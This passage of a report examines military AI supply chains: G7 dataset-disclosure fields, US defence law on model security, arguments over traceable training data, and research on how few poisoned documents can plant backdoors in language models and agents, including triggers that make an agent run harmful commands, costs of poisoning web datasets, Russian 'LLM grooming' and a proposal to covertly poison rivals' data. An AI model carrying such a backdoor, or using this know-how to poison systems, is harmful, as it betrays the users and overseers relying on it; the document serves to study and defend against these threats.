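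### The G7's ten dataset fields

The idea returned in May 2026 as voluntary advice. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published the minimum contents of what it calls a software bill of materials for AI. The contents fall into seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The dataset group has ten fields:

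| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Name | The name its creator gave the dataset |
| Description | Its main use, such as pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation, and possibly whether it is public |
| Content | The subject matter and format |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference |
| Hash | A cryptographic hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | The creator and sources, how they collected, processed and labelled the data, and how they made any synthetic data |
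| Statistical properties | Measures such as the mean and variance, where relevant |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyrighted, sensitive or national-security data |
| Dependency relationship | The software used to create and maintain it, and any dataset it largely derives from |
| Licence | The terms of use |

The G7 list fills several of the gaps that Trail of Bits saw in the Army's plan. It includes labelling steps and data processing, and it links to a separate list of hardware. A developer who mixed real infrared frames with rendered ones would describe how the rendered ones were made. But each entry describes a whole dataset, so unlike the signed ledger in the approach from NSA and its partners, it cannot identify the analyst who mislabelled one frame.

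Some fields could be awkward to fill in for reasons other than trade secrets. A company that completes the sensitivity field truthfully, for example, may have to admit that its training data includes copyrighted work or personal information. Because the G7 agencies require none of this, the company can leave the field blank or publish no list at all.

The agencies themselves say that an ingredient list is not enough on its own and must connect to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners and advisories. Such a list is of little use for a recall unless someone also announces which ingredients are bad, and Trail of Bits found no robust public database of weaknesses in AI models and their data.

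Courtney has proposed a stricter military version. It would add the full training history, a list of every pre-trained component, the results of testers' attacks on the model, and the government's rights to each part. Courtney expects friction with some vendors but argues that the list would save time overall. If the Navy wants a maintenance model that the Air Force has already certified, its testers do not have to look at the Air Force's evidence. A standard record kept with the model would give them a starting point.

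Courtney would also match the checks to the risk. An office chatbot would get an automated review within 72 hours, and a logistics or intelligence aid would get 15 days if another service had already certified it. Targeting systems would go through the full process. This is a sensible compromise, although the hardest cases would still miss Hegseth's 30-day target.

### The objection to untraceable models in targeting

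Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that faster review cannot make commercial foundation models suitable for targeting. The paper covers intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

Khlaaf and colleagues base their main argument on a rule of military and safety-critical engineering: developers must be able to trace every component through development and manufacture, since otherwise nobody can guarantee that an opponent has not compromised one. Commercial foundation models do not meet this standard. Their developers train them on enormous collections of web data whose sources they cannot fully document. The models also depend on many people who select data, write examples and rate answers, and an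 opponent could recruit some of them. A rater who deliberately gives bad scores can degrade the model or steer it on selected subjects. Khlaaf and colleagues add that attackers can get around safeguards or fine-tuning added later, so a military buyer cannot use these to fix the problem. They conclude that military and commercial models may have to stay separate.

They also see a risk to civilians. Commercial training data contains personal information that companies scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and a model trained on it could help someone find and target people. Attackers can recover some training data just by questioning a model. Blocking the sale of the original data would therefore not be enough if the models trained on it stayed on sale.

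The argument from traceability is strongest as a reason for suspicion, because a buyer who knows nothing about a model's data cannot rule out a compromised source. But full traceability would not provide the guarantee that Khlaaf and colleagues want, because an authorised analyst can still sign a false label. Their main example of harm is also indirect. They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza, as a precedent for relying on error-prone predictions, but acknowledge that none of them is a foundation model. The example supports general caution about AI in targeting more than a rule about undocumented data.

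They also concede that models built exclusively for the military would still make mistakes, and that attackers could still extract data from them. They therefore recommend first assessing whether anyone can build such models without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate. So far, suppliers have mostly not offered such models. AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense* includes the complaint that some companies are instead proposing models pre-trained on commercial data.

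Whether a traceable model is feasible depends on its job. Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector needed no undocumented data because it could start from random weights and learn from the Army's own film. An army could reasonably demand a complete record of the training data for a detector like this, but could not easily do so for a language model that summarises intelligence reports, because such a model needs a vast amount of general text to be useful.

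However, language models are already used in work close to targeting. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* mentions that the US military has used commercial models in classified settings to analyse targets in Iran. In March 2026 Khlaaf told NBC News that it was "very dangerous" to sell speed as strategic when the models were so inaccurate, and called this a cover for indiscriminate targeting. The AI Now Institute reproduces the remark and describes a podcast from September in which Khlaaf discussed why military AI is far less reliable than its marketing suggests.

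This later criticism is more about accuracy than origins, and in principle it is easier to settle, because the Pentagon can measure how often a model misidentifies a target without knowing anything about the training data. Outsiders can't check claims about either accuracy or origins. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The resulting prototypes became the basis for AI tools now on classified networks. The Intercept had to sue for the documents, and many were heavily redacted.

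### Training commercial models on classified data

Until 2026, commercial language models could process classified documents but were not trained on them. Processing a report doesn't change a model's weights, but training on it does, and the model may permanently retain some of the report's contents.

In March 2026 a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, a copy of the model would be trained at an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

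The plan would give the Pentagon a good record of the last stage of training but no better record of the earlier stages. A language model adapted to reports on enemy armour might have learned from 50,000 signed, traceable military documents, but also from billions of web pages that nobody outside the company can list.

Training on classified data would also mean protecting the model itself, since it would contain sensitive intelligence. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review's warning that this poses "unique security risks". The extraction attacks that worry Khlaaf and colleagues add to the danger. If a model learns from reports by several secret sources, a user cleared for one of them might be able to extract information from another. The obvious precaution is to train separate models for separate groups of users,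 but then each model learns from less data, and some of the faster sharing that Hegseth wants is lost.

Vincent reported that by September 2026 about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models. The military therefore uses commercial models widely on secret networks, but it can do so without training them on secrets. According to Military Times, OpenAI says that data on the unclassified GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and is not used to train OpenAI's public or commercial models.

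### What Congress asked for

Congress has tried to satisfy both sides. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains several provisions on the security of military AI.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, so that systems can withstand corruption and unauthorised changes. The section also required the department to review its existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The report must cover the risks of unauthorised AI software and of models from foreign countries of concern.

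U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) names data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. It requires the Defense Department to write a security framework and then change its purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. The framework covers an AI system's training data as well as its code and weights. The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. A status update was due on 16 June 2026.

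Section 1513 also orders the department to weigh the security benefits of each new requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It does not require suppliers to show the government their training data or even a list of datasets. The department could ask for such a list under the framework, or it could decide that the delay and the objections outweigh the benefits. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) think Hegseth's strategy indicates that the department is likely to favor speed, and they urge Congress to check that the weighing is rigorous. A statement accompanying the act is somewhat firmer on disclosure. Courtney reports that it indicates policies on software bills of materials should also apply to AI systems "where feasible".

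Two other sections affect provenance less directly. Section 1532 bans the department from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its affiliate High Flyer, or China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Section 6602 requires the intelligence agencies to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt policies and contract terms that make this possible. Both descriptions come from the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

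The ban is a simple provenance rule, since it judges a model by the company or country that made it. An official can easily apply it to a product with DeepSeek's name on it. It is harder to apply to a contractor's detector that started from someone else's downloadable weights, because the official needs to know which model it was built from. Knowing this matters more when agencies reuse models. If six agencies use a model that one of them built, they save five rounds of development, but a backdoor in it reaches all six.

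The timetables favour speed. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The department-wide framework for assessing models, which another section of the act requires, is not due until June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues also looked at the July versions of the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 act, which included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and promoting competition between AI suppliers.

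### What a buyer can check without seeing the data

A buyer can use a hash and signature to confirm that the delivered model is the one the supplier approved, and can measure the model's performance on its own images. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's testing manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. A buyer that cannot see the training data cannot directly check for overlap. The simplest solution is to record the finished model's hash before filming the test vehicles, so that the footage cannot have been in the training set.

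Suppose the infrared detector then finds the T-72 in all 300 test frames. If it really missed 1 percent of such tanks, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. The buyer can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent in those conditions. The calculation assumes 300 independent views, and 300 consecutive frames of one tank are closer to a single view. Nor does it cover a trigger that nobody filmed.

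A hash can also commit a supplier to a statement about data it keeps secret. The supplier gives the buyer a hash of each training dataset at delivery. If a problem appears later, a cleared inspector can visit the supplier, recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody has replaced the datasets. The buyer never receives the images. This would address much of the objection to the Army's plan, though a company might still refuse to let in an inspector.

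The inspector could not confirm that the list was complete. A supplier that left out an embarrassing dataset would still pass, because no simple test of the weights reveals everything a model has learned from. Retraining the model on the listed data and comparing the results might expose a large omission, but this is hardly affordable for a leading language model, though it is for a small detector. Buyers of leading language models therefore depend on the supplier's word and on any penalties the contract sets for false statements.

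Replacing a model quickly limits the damage if that word turns out to be wrong. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The department had fallen out with Anthropic in February over the company's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and designated it a supply-chain risk. Moving to other suppliers was a priority, but the department still hadn't finished some seven months later. It could face a similar wait if it discovered that its main model had been poisoned.

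Michael would keep several models available. This protects the buyer if a supplier withdraws or falls behind, but it may not protect against poisoned training data. Models from two companies could have learned the same hidden behaviour from the same web pages, and without a list of each model's datasets, the buyer cannot tell whether its backup is independent.

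## How little poisoned data is enough

Two commercial models can learn the same hidden behaviour from the web only if enough poisoned pages reach both. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the training data, though the number needed depends heavily on what the opponent wants the model to do. Researchers used to measure the amount needed as a percentage, which made the largest models look safest, because even 0.1 percent of a huge collection is more text than an outsider could easily plant.

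### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during training.

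With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. With 100, it failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model read 260 billion tokens in total, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent,

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035 percent, some 22 times as large, yet the backdoor was about equally strong.

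The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. In the curve they fitted to the results, the success rate depends on the product

(ln n) × 0.86^β,

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by a factor of 1.67, and three or four more poisoned examples are enough to cancel that out. The researchers caution that other curves could fit the same data, but a hundredfold increase in clean data clearly gave little protection.

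*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on an AI agent with 4 billion weights. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point, and the training loss gave no sign of the backdoor.

### Harder goals need more poison

The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and would do limited harm in a military system. They did not test whether this backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a smaller test, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch to German, then trained it on examples of correct behaviour. This training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

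In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model (4 billion weights) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. It did so in about half of single attempts.

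The two figures of 250 are not quite comparable, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens and held about an eighth as much text in total as those in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. But even 2,500 documents, with slightly more text than in that experiment, produced the command on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. A harmful action that has to survive clean training seems to need far more poisoned data than gibberish does.

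It is also unclear whether the required number stays constant for such actions. With one type of trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 20.8 percent of prompts in a 1.7-billion-weight model, but on only 0.8 percent in a 4-billion-weight model trained on two and a half times as much text. Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests once, and results varied widely in the tests they repeated, so the difference could be chance. When they held the poisoned share of the training data at 0.1 percent, larger models were more vulnerable.

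The stage at which poison enters training also matters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 (2 percent) of the 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests gave the attack a success rate above 90 percent. A later round of clean training deactivated the backdoor. A supplier who contributes to the last round of training may therefore need much less poison than one who contributes to an earlier round.

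### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them kept answering in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, requested with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

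Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the model learns

tendency to use German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael).

In the poisoned lists both features are always present, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data. Training tends to put most of the weight on a, and the model is then unlikely to use German when someone named Michael asks for a short story. The clean lists contain the number task without Michael or the influence of German, so they push a towards 0, which forces b towards 1.

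The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of handwritten digits and mislabelled them as sevens. The trained network then misread 9.8 percent of other patched digits as sevens. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without patches, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. Small images of digits are very different from infrared video, but the result should concern any ministry that tests a contractor's data by training a model on that data alone. The test could miss a backdoor, which the ministry could then activate by mixing in its own good footage. The German experiment still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

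### Poisoning collections from the web

The researchers in these experiments controlled the training data, so they did not have to get poison past anyone. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could insert poisoned data. They studied ten public image collections that consist of lists of web addresses, some of which had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of a collection, depending on which one.

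The team bought some addresses, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, it saw more than 800 downloads it could have poisoned. In a separate test on its own computers, it replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025 percent. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified one chosen image as intended in 60 percent of trials.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles in the copies that developers download, even if editors soon reversed the changes on the live site. They expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker below that figure. For the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. This could matter to an intelligence agency that needs a model for a language with little text online outside Wikipedia.

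Some of these weaknesses remain. After the researchers' warning, six collections published hashes of their images, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. But three collections released later came without hashes. Checking is also wasteful, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hashes. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded about 62 percent of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless.

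An opponent can also write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering:

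0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 percent.

At that rate, placing 250 comments in a training set would require trying to post on about 190,000 pages. Automated posting could plausibly manage this, but the comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The page estimate relies on one public set of filters, and a private developer's may be stricter. A filter that removed 90 percent of the remaining poison would raise the number of pages needed to about 1.9 million. Advertisements failed because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

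### Small military image sets

A detector for enemy vehicles is trained on far fewer images than a web-trained model, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a much larger share of its training set. Poisoning 10 percent of a set the size of TNO's 1,456 vehicle pictures would take only about 146 images. The patch attack that Liezenga and colleagues tried on those pictures needed a large poisoned share to work well, but in a set that small, a large share is still not many images.

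That looks very different from the 1,000 images in 400 million that Carlini and colleagues needed, but they wanted a model to misread one particular picture, while the TNO patch had to work in any picture. Neither experiment used infrared or radar images. A coloured patch has no direct equivalent in a radar image, so neither result gives a reliable poison rate for a SAR classifier.

An attacker targeting a small archive is likely to find access a bigger obstacle than volume. An outsider can't add frames to the Army's desert recordings by posting them online. Someone with access may need to poison only a few hundred frames. But an analyst looking through 1,456 pictures is much more likely to notice 146 bad ones than anyone is to find 250 poisoned documents in a web crawl.

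### Routes into a military dataset

An opponent without access to the archive may still be able to influence the data that goes into it or the model a developer starts from.

| Route | What the opponent has to control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Pages or images that developers collect | Filters remove most planted material, and later training may weaken its effect |
| Commercial imagery | A supplier's files, or the scene its sensors record | There are few suppliers, and they can sign their files |
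| Labelling contractor | One or more people who assign labels | A second, independent labeller may disagree |
| Insider | Someone with access to the archive or training system | Vetting, access logs and the danger of exposure |
| Pre-trained model | Data that an earlier developer used | The opponent may not know which model the military will choose |

The web is the easiest route for poisoning a language model, but it is also the hardest to use precisely, because the opponent doesn't know which pages a developer will keep or what training will follow. Poisoned data can then affect military systems built on pre-trained models. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5 against 58.3 percent for the largest), so a buyer who checked only general ability would not have detected the poisoning.

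For a vehicle detector, contractors and insiders are the greater worry. They work close to the final stage of training, where tens of poisoned examples were enough in the fine-tuning experiments, and their false labels can carry valid signatures. But recruiting them is risky for an attacker, and a contractor's employee may not know which images will matter. Weak access controls, such as those auditors found on the Pentagon's Advana platform, make poisoning easier for an insider.

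Commercial imagery lies somewhere in between. Breaking into a satellite company to change its pictures would be difficult, and signed files would expose any change made after delivery. An opponent could more easily stage the scene the satellite photographs, for instance with physical decoys.

No case of a poisoned military training set has been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful backdoor stays hidden and an army that found one would have good reason to keep quiet. The civilian record is slightly more reassuring. Carlini and colleagues searched two large image collections for signs that someone had bought expired web addresses to plant altered pictures, and found no malicious case.

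### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is suspected of trying to influence AI systems. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the network's apparent method "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers describe influencing chatbots as the network's possible aim.

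Estimates of its output differ. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives more than 3.6 million articles for 2024, or about 9,900 a day. Pulse Z, citing a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports about 6,000 a day for that year and a later peak of 23,000.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network had spread, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate in everyday use. It also doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them through a live web search. If few other sites discuss a rumour, a search may return mainly the pages that spread it.

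The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the material enters training data, but NewsGuard's result cannot establish this. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search. The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from search within minutes, while removing its influence from a model's weights may require retraining. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to show whether the material came from search or training data.

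Pravda articles could reach training sets through Wikipedia, which many developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite the network's sites. Even then, the effect might be small. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over another. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text raised their largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After clean instruction training, the preference was 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. That model had 1.3 billion weights, and current commercial models are far larger, so this is a rough guide at best.

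Live search may be a more immediate danger to military users than poisoned training data. An intelligence assistant that searches the web can repeat a planted story the day it appears, even if none of its training data was poisoned. The INSS primer on data poisoning notes that users may never see the original manipulation, only its effect on the answer.

### The argument for poisoning rivals' data

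Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should exploit the same weakness by secretly poisoning the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. The institute is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but the views are Conti's own.

Conti argues that rivals increasingly depend on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that poisoned data could weaken those systems before a war starts, so that an enemy drone, for example, might fail to recognise American vehicles. He thinks poisoning data costs little compared with finding the poison. He expects some benefit even if the rival only suspects poisoning, because commanders who distrust their AI may return to slower human methods. He says the surest way to introduce the poison would be through an engineer on the other side, but that this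 would also be the most difficult and riskiest.

Under Title 50 of the US Code, covert action already requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. As a matter of policy, Conti would also apply the main principles of the law of armed conflict in peacetime. Planners would choose military systems as targets, seek a concrete advantage and design the poison to act only in defined military situations.

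He acknowledges several dangers. Rivals could retaliate, and the United States is especially exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, the rival could blame Washington. The practice could also reduce trust in AI around the world.

The experiments also suggest that the attacker would have little control over the result. Hu and colleagues ran the same experiment three times with their mid-sized model and got success rates ranging from 24 to 84 percent, and later clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. American planners could seldom test their poison on the rival's model, so they might count on a weakness that no longer existed or cause errors they never intended. A detector that no longer recognises American tanks may label them as something harmless, but it could also start to label buses as tanks.

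Poison planted in public data would be even harder to contain, because allies, hospitals and American companies may train on the same files. An agent inside a military laboratory could target the poison more narrowly, but the laboratory might share its model or sell it abroad. Conti's condition that the poison act only in defined military situations is therefore hard to guarantee.

Conti's essay is a proposal and does not reveal an existing programme, but Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* presents such attacks as current American practice. A rival that believed this might check its archives more carefully, or feel justified in poisoning American ones.

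## Whether authentic records of a staged scene can be caught

A rival who searched an archive for altered files would not detect a scene that an enemy had staged before the camera recorded it. The record can have a perfect chain of custody even when the "launcher" it shows is a plywood or rubber decoy.

Deception in war is well documented, but nobody has publicly shown that a staged scene changed what a military model learned. In nearly all the known cases, the deceivers wanted to fool commanders, soldiers or weapons at the time, and any effect on later training is an inference.

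### Decoys, voices and flags

Russia builds decoy drones to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse the defenders about which drones are real threats. The Associated Press's *Operation False Target* describes a factory that was making hundreds of them, and *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that Russia sends dozens almost every night. Each decoy produces genuine video and radar recordings. If an analyst labels a decoy as an armed Shahed, a detector trained on the footage will learn the error.

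Sound and radio can mislead in the same way. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Ryan and Singer describe how the Ukrainians then attacked somewhere else, using only robots. A Russian microphone would have made an authentic recording that falsely suggested infantry were present. The Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* recounts how a US Army deception unit in the Second World War imitated the radio networks of real divisions, including their slang. A listening post could have logged the correct frequency and time but the wrong unit.

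Camouflage can corrupt labels by omission. If an annotator overlooks a tank under netting, the frame enters the archive with no box around the tank. The training software treats the tank as background and penalises the detector for finding it. Although the crew only wanted to hide from the drone overhead, the missing label could make the detector more likely to miss other tanks later.

Some Russian deceptions target people who map the front. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) that since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have slipped into places Russia does not hold and raised flags for the camera. In June 2026, Russian sources also began using AI at scale to insert soldiers and flags into real footage. ISW counted at least 35 suspected videos in three months, and detection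 software flagged at least ten with high confidence. Checking the location exposes neither trick, because the footage usually shows the claimed village. Close inspection may reveal an inserted soldier, but it won't expose a staged flag-raising, because those soldiers were really there. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces says in razomua.media's *False Flags in the South* that Ukrainian troops destroy such groups almost immediately after a drone has photographed them.

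Ukraine's battle-management system, DELTA, can create a similar false impression without any forgery. It records where Russian troops have entered, which President Zelenskyy said is different from controlling the territory, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements*. He also accused Russia of exploiting this difference to make Ukraine's partner governments think Ukraine is losing, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*. A model that learned to treat every entry as an occupation would be misled in the same way.

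Chinese military writers discuss deceiving AI more directly. Their "counter-data operations" include slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, the defenders set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units, which fooled the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting. By the time the organisers stopped the exercise, the attackers had revealed their positions and lost more than half their artillery units. The targeting system was already in use, and the article does not mention any later training.

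### Behaviour held back for war

Even an archive with correct labels can mislead if an opponent has never shown how it will behave in a war. American doctrine uses the term "wartime reserve modes" for settings that an army keeps secret until wartime. A radar crew, for example, may avoid certain pulse patterns in peacetime. Ten years of peacetime recordings will then contain no examples of those patterns, and a classifier trained on the recordings may match the patterns to the wrong radar or miss them.

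A 2021 article in Military Review, a US Army journal, recommends that American units mask and simulate their own signatures in peacetime, partly to influence the data on which rivals train their AI targeting systems. It would save many of the masking measures for a real crisis, because if a unit cut its radio emissions on every deployment, a rival would learn to look for signs that are harder to hide. The article does not claim that any unit has done this.

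In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) expected armies to limit their rivals' chances of collecting real examples, for instance by mixing false artefacts into their genuine signals. The Modern War Institute recommends peacetime deception so that an enemy cannot form an accurate picture of normal activity.

In 1973 Egypt convinced Israel that its preparations for war were large routine exercises, as Ryan and Singer recount. A warning model trained on earlier manoeuvres, each correctly labelled "exercise", might well have made the same mistake.

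A second sensor cannot detect a radar mode that nobody has used. Developers can simulate plausible modes, allow the classifier to label unfamiliar signals "unknown", and retrain it quickly once fighting starts. Combat data is valuable partly because a long war gives armies strong reasons to use capabilities they have held back. However, developers can learn little from footage of Russian forces in Ukraine about what China is keeping in reserve.

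### Ukraine's shared battlefield data

Ukraine opened its combat data to allies in March 2026. The people doing the fighting supply that data, a deputy defence minister said in Defense News' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026). The platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones, and the ministry keeps adding more.

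Companies train their models in a closed computing environment and cannot download the footage. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the release to protect soldiers, as Livingstone reported in September. Applicants must not be under sanctions or have owners or managers with ties to Russia. Access is free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report.

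The ministry announced that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs by September, and that three of the resulting products were already in combat (LB.ua, *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs*, 2026). Up to 12 British companies are to join them after export-control checks. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026).

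Less is public about the labels. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a fuller summary of the New York Times report, describes a large amount of raw footage and thousands of labelled videos sorted by subject, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. In its announcements, the ministry does not explain who labels the frames, how many people check each label or how many separate scenes the frames come from.

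The number of scenes matters because 5 million consecutive frames, at 30 a second, would make only about 46 hours of video. A drone that circles one decoy for a minute records 1,800 frames of it, so a single rubber launcher could supply a large share of the examples of a rare type.

The announcements do not describe any check for decoys either, and "decoy" is not among the types of target they list. The platform's security follows American standards, and large consulting firms audit it every year, but these measures protect the data from theft and tampering and do not detect decoys. Ukrainian analysts may well have a way of finding them, since their own side uses decoys, including mock Starlink terminals, according to UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. Publishing such a method would help Russia defeat it, and the ministry had earlier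 declined to give Reuters' Hunder any information about Avengers.

The published performance figures do not show whether staged scenes can be caught. The ministry reports that its AI finds 70 percent of enemy targets in drone video. The head of a company that trained a model on the platform told the New York Times that fewer than 5 percent of the model's detections in training were false. According to UNIAN, the tests count false detections and misses. If a dummy tank is labeled as a tank in the test data, reporting it as a tank counts as a correct detection.

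Украина.ру's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, argues that a systematic error in labelling decoys or camouflaged vehicles would pass into the models of every company that uses the shared data. The reasoning is sound, though the outlet has an obvious interest in disparaging the project. The article also points out that an engineer whose model mistakes a wooden dummy for a real gun has to study the frames where it failed, which is slow when access to them is so restricted.

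### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

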